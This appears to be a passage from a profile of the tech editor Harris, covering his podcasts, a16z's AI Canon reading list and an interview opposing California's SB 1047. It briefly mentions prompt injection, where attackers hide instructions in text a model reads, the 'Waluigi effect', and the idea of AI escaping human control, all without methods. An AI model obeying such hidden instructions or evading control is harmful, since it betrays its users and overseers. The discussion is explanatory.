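The show took money from sponsors and named them. In September 2017 ARCHITECHT labelled an interview with a co-founder of the security company ScaleFT a "special, sponsored episode". The American bank Capital One sponsored two episodes in the autumn of 2018. One featured a Capital One vice president, and the other was the conversation with Hwang about ethical AI, which Harris recorded at the bank's campus in Richmond, Virginia. The conversation covered AI in banking, but there is no sign that Capital One chose the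 questions or edited the answers.

The choice of guests was a more constant influence. In 12 of the last 15 episodes before the break, at least one guest came from a company that sold the kind of technology under discussion. These guests knew the subject well but had reason to present their own products favorably, so the quality of the interviews depended a good deal on how hard Harris pressed them. In an Apple Podcasts review of ARCHITECHT, a listener who had followed Harris since Gigaom found the interviews deep and "not fluff", and disliked only the show's name.

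## What has he done at Andreessen Horowitz?

Harris has worked at Andreessen Horowitz as an editor and interviewer, first for its online magazine, Future, and later for two of its investment teams. His main AI projects there are the AI Canon, a 2023 reading list he compiled with two of the firm's partners, and AI + a16z, a podcast that began in 2024. He also interviewed a general partner about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the partner wanted legislators to reject.

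### From Future to Infra and American Dynamism

The date Harris joined Andreessen Horowitz is not on record, but it was probably between June 2021 and late 2022. He wrote for Future, which the firm opened and closed on those dates. At VMware, his previous employer, he posted podcasts regularly until 23 April 2021. One more post is dated 4 January 2023, but VMware may have published or re-dated it after he left.

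Future called him an "editorial partner" who focused on AI and enterprise technology, meaning the software and systems that companies buy. He shares the byline on several articles with an expert, as the editor of an interview might. He wrote about deep learning with Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, who had been a guest on Harris's podcast in 2017. Other articles covered databases, networking and the security of outside code used in programs.

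His title varied after that. In January 2024 he and Martin Casado, an a16z general partner, interviewed Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, in Washington. The episode notes list Harris as "enterprise editor". By June he was "venture editor". In November 2025 a16z described him as an editor who managed "the content workflow across the Infra and American Dynamism teams". Whether he still has that job in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

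The Infra team invests in computing systems, data tools and AI models. The American Dynamism practice backs companies it considers to be in the national interest. Its fields include aerospace, defense, public safety, education, housing and manufacturing, according to a list quoted in Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*. Boyle, a general partner, set out the idea in an essay, and by March 2025 the practice had a $600 million fund, according to *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025).

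Some of this work is politically contentious. In *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026), David Ulevitch, who runs the fund, sided against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the government may use AI companies' technology. In 2014, Harris had worried about what governments could do with better data. He manages what the team publishes, but that doesn't show whether he agrees with Ulevitch.

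### The AI Canon

The AI Canon came out on 25 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT. beSpacific's *AI Canon* credits it to Harris, Matt Bornstein and Guido Appenzeller. The list starts with articles for people new to AI and moves on to courses, technical explanations, guides to building products, market analysis and research papers. A beginner might start with Stephen Wolfram's long explanation of how ChatGPT works. The research papers include "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

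Each entry has a sentence or two on why it is worth reading, and some of these notes are quite candid. The authors recommend lessons from Pinecone, a database company, "despite being branded vendor content". They call OpenAI's report on GPT-4 "the latest and greatest", but say it is known mostly for how little it reveals.

In the thread a16z's *AI Canon*, the firm announced the canon as a collection of third-party resources. That is true of the technical sections, but the market analysis is mostly by a16z, itself an investor. That section has nine entries under "a16z thinking" and four under "other perspectives", one of which links to an a16z podcast.

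a16z's *AI Canon* has no section on safety or on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Several entries do cover methods that came out of alignment research. Four deal with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The canon also lists Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles.

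Harris and his co-authors value these methods mainly for making better products. They say human feedback makes models "more predictable and human-friendly" and helped bring them to consumers. They list an essay on the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to behave one way can make it easier to bring out the opposite behavior, but call the essay "interesting mostly" for its theory of prompting. They warn most plainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and call it a potentially serious security problem with no perfect solution.

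The canon leaves out Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had prompted Harris's 2014 article, and has no separate entry for the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. Readers would find the subject only by following links to broader works, such as Stanford's paper on the opportunities and risks of foundation models. This is a large gap in a list presented as a canon, though the omission makes some sense in a guide for people who want to build products. It isn't clear which of the three authors chose or described which entries.

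### AI + a16z

a16z (2024) launched the podcast on 12 April 2024 with two episodes. In the first, Harris and Bornstein talked to Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks about how businesses were adopting language models. The second was a panel on open-source AI. Most episodes since then have been interviews of about 40 minutes, usually between an a16z partner and the founder of a technology company.

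In mid-May 2026, a podcast directory listed Harris as the publisher of a16z's show and gave its episode count as 96. Another listing for a16z had 101 episodes by July. The firm has not confirmed that Harris is the publisher, and directories often copy the publisher's name from a podcast's feed, where an old name can remain for years.

Harris was on the show often in its first months. He hosted a discussion of the generative AI market in May 2024, and that summer he joined other a16z staff to interview founders working on image generation, AI agents and cybersecurity. The last episode whose notes name him as a speaker came out on 13 September 2024. He probably conducted two more interviews that October, since a16z's notes for each mention only him and one guest. His name last appears in May 2025, in a list of people to follow. Partners such as Casado, Bornstein and Yoko Li led many episodes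 in the first half of 2026, and several others came from outside podcasts. Harris may still have been working on the show off air.

In the September 2024 episode, Harris interviewed Nikhil Buduma, co-founder of Ambience, which makes AI software for health care. Buduma thought the most valuable new companies would combine their own models with applications for a single industry. He advised founders to spend years learning that industry, because a model is only part of the product. The product also has to use the right data and fit the way people already work, and customers need help changing their habits.

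One of the October episodes was about the shortage of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Anjney Midha, then an a16z general partner, explained that large companies could outbid start-ups and sign longer contracts. A start-up that did commit to a large order might be left with chips it couldn't use. Training needs chips for a limited time, while inference, the work of answering users, continues as long as the product has customers. A company with a popular product can therefore move its older chips to inference and buy new ones for training, but one without customers has to keep training on outdated hardware.

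Midha then described Oxygen, a program through which a16z supplies GPUs to companies it has invested in. The explanation is useful, but it also gives founders a reason to take the firm's money.

### The firm's interest in AI policy

The firm makes money when the companies it backs become more valuable, so it has a direct interest in how governments regulate AI. The podcast's notes include a warning that a16z may hold investments in the companies discussed. For example, the notes for Harris's June 2024 interview with the head of Ideogram, an image-generation company, link to an article titled "Investing in Ideogram".

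In "Why AI Will Save the World", a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen argued that AI would not kill everyone or ruin society. The firm presented the essay as an answer to a "moral panic" that was influencing policy, and its AI page featured the essay alongside the AI Canon in July 2026. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (July 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.

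The firm also spends money on politics. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order aimed at undermining state AI laws. Tyler Johnston belongs to The Midas Project, a critic of the firm, and his article strongly criticizes many of the firm's investments.

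Guests on AI + a16z have argued for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, compared a language model to a programming language and said regulators should look at the applications people build with it. Ian Webster, whose company PromptFoo tests AI systems for weaknesses, wanted the safety debate to focus on harms already occurring. Midha interviewed both of them, and he made the case for regulating uses himself when talking with Harris.

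### The episode on SB 1047

On 21 May 2024, the California Senate voted 32 to 1 to pass SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Midha and Harris discussed it on 6 June in *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an episode of the firm's main podcast rather than of AI + a16z. An edited transcript, published on 19 June, labels the questions "a16z", but they are presumably Harris's, since the episode page describes the text as his conversation with Midha.

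The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. An amendment limited it to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. According to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), developers would have to certify before training that a model would not provide "hazardous capabilities", and put safeguards in place. They could be liable for harm other people did with the model. A new state agency would set standards, and a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the agency could go to jail for perjury.

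Midha first objected to the computing threshold, saying that better methods and cheaper computing would soon bring many smaller developers under the law. But better methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so more such models would fall below the threshold. Cheaper computing would push more models above it, but would also bring their cost below $100 million, where the bill would no longer apply.

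Harris supported the objection with a poor example. He said that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s had enough computing power for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example" and did not correct him. The bill's limit applied to the total operations used to train a model, not to a computer's speed. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10²⁶. Harris may have been thinking of US export rules, which classed the G4 as a supercomputer in 1999 because of its speed. That episode shows how quickly a fixed limit can become outdated.

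Harris's best question was whether the $100 million condition made the computing threshold obsolete. Midha answered that nobody had defined the cost of training, which might include researchers' salaries, earlier training runs or the original cost of a model that the developer had only modified. These were real gaps in the bill, but most start-ups spend far less than $100 million on a model, however they count it. The last gap mattered most, because a small company might adapt a very expensive open model.

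Midha compared the bill's liability rules to holding a carmaker responsible for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. He said developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models, which is impossible, and that founders would move elsewhere rather than risk jail or financial ruin. The firm's own summary mentions jail only for misleading the agency. Midha was more persuasive about open-source AI. A company can't control what others do with a model it publishes, so broad liability might discourage it from publishing, which would hurt start-ups that rely on such models. He gave Mistral, one of a16z's investments, as an example of a company whose open models others build on.

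Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, answered the liability objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast by saying that technology companies wrongly assumed nobody could sue them over software. Some laws do protect them, such as Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts. But ordinary American law on harm makes no general exception for damage done by a computer. If Calvin is right, developers already faced some liability, and Midha's proposal of "zero liability at the model layer" would have given them a new exemption. Calvin's answer doesn't settle how much responsibility a developer should bear after someone else changes the model.

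The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous AI models were. Midha called models neutral tools, like databases, and thought it highly unlikely that one would go rogue or make weapons of mass destruction. He accepted that they could help criminals work faster and on a larger scale, but said the methods, such as phishing and deepfakes, were the same as before. He wanted more money for AI that defends against attacks, penalties for people who misuse models, and faster open-source development.

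Part of that argument has become less convincing. In December 2025, Matt Knight of OpenAI described on the firm's podcast Aardvark, an AI agent that had found a flaw in OpenSSH, one of the most closely inspected programs in the world. A system that can discover unknown flaws does more than help attackers work faster. It also helps defenders, as Midha had hoped, so it doesn't prove that SB 1047 was the right response.

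Harris said little about his own opinion of the bill, though he called open-source projects "hugely important". In some of his questions he assumed that the bill was a threat, and he never put its supporters' case to Midha in the transcript. Near the end he asked what a concerned founder or engineer could do, and Midha told listeners to read the bill, ask their assembly members to vote no and speak up online. The interview was therefore partly a campaign message, although a16z says in its standard notice that such views belong to the individuals who express them.

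The dispute continued through the summer. Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024) described the bill as a flashpoint in arguments over safety and security, federal and state power, and whether to regulate models or their users. In August, amendments removed the new agency and the criminal penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill despite opposition from Casado, who technology podcast hosts Aarthi and Sriram said had "really lead the charge" against it.

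Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Like Midha, he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. But while Midha feared that the law would burden harmless models, Newsom warned that it could miss small, specialized ones that were just as dangerous as the largest.
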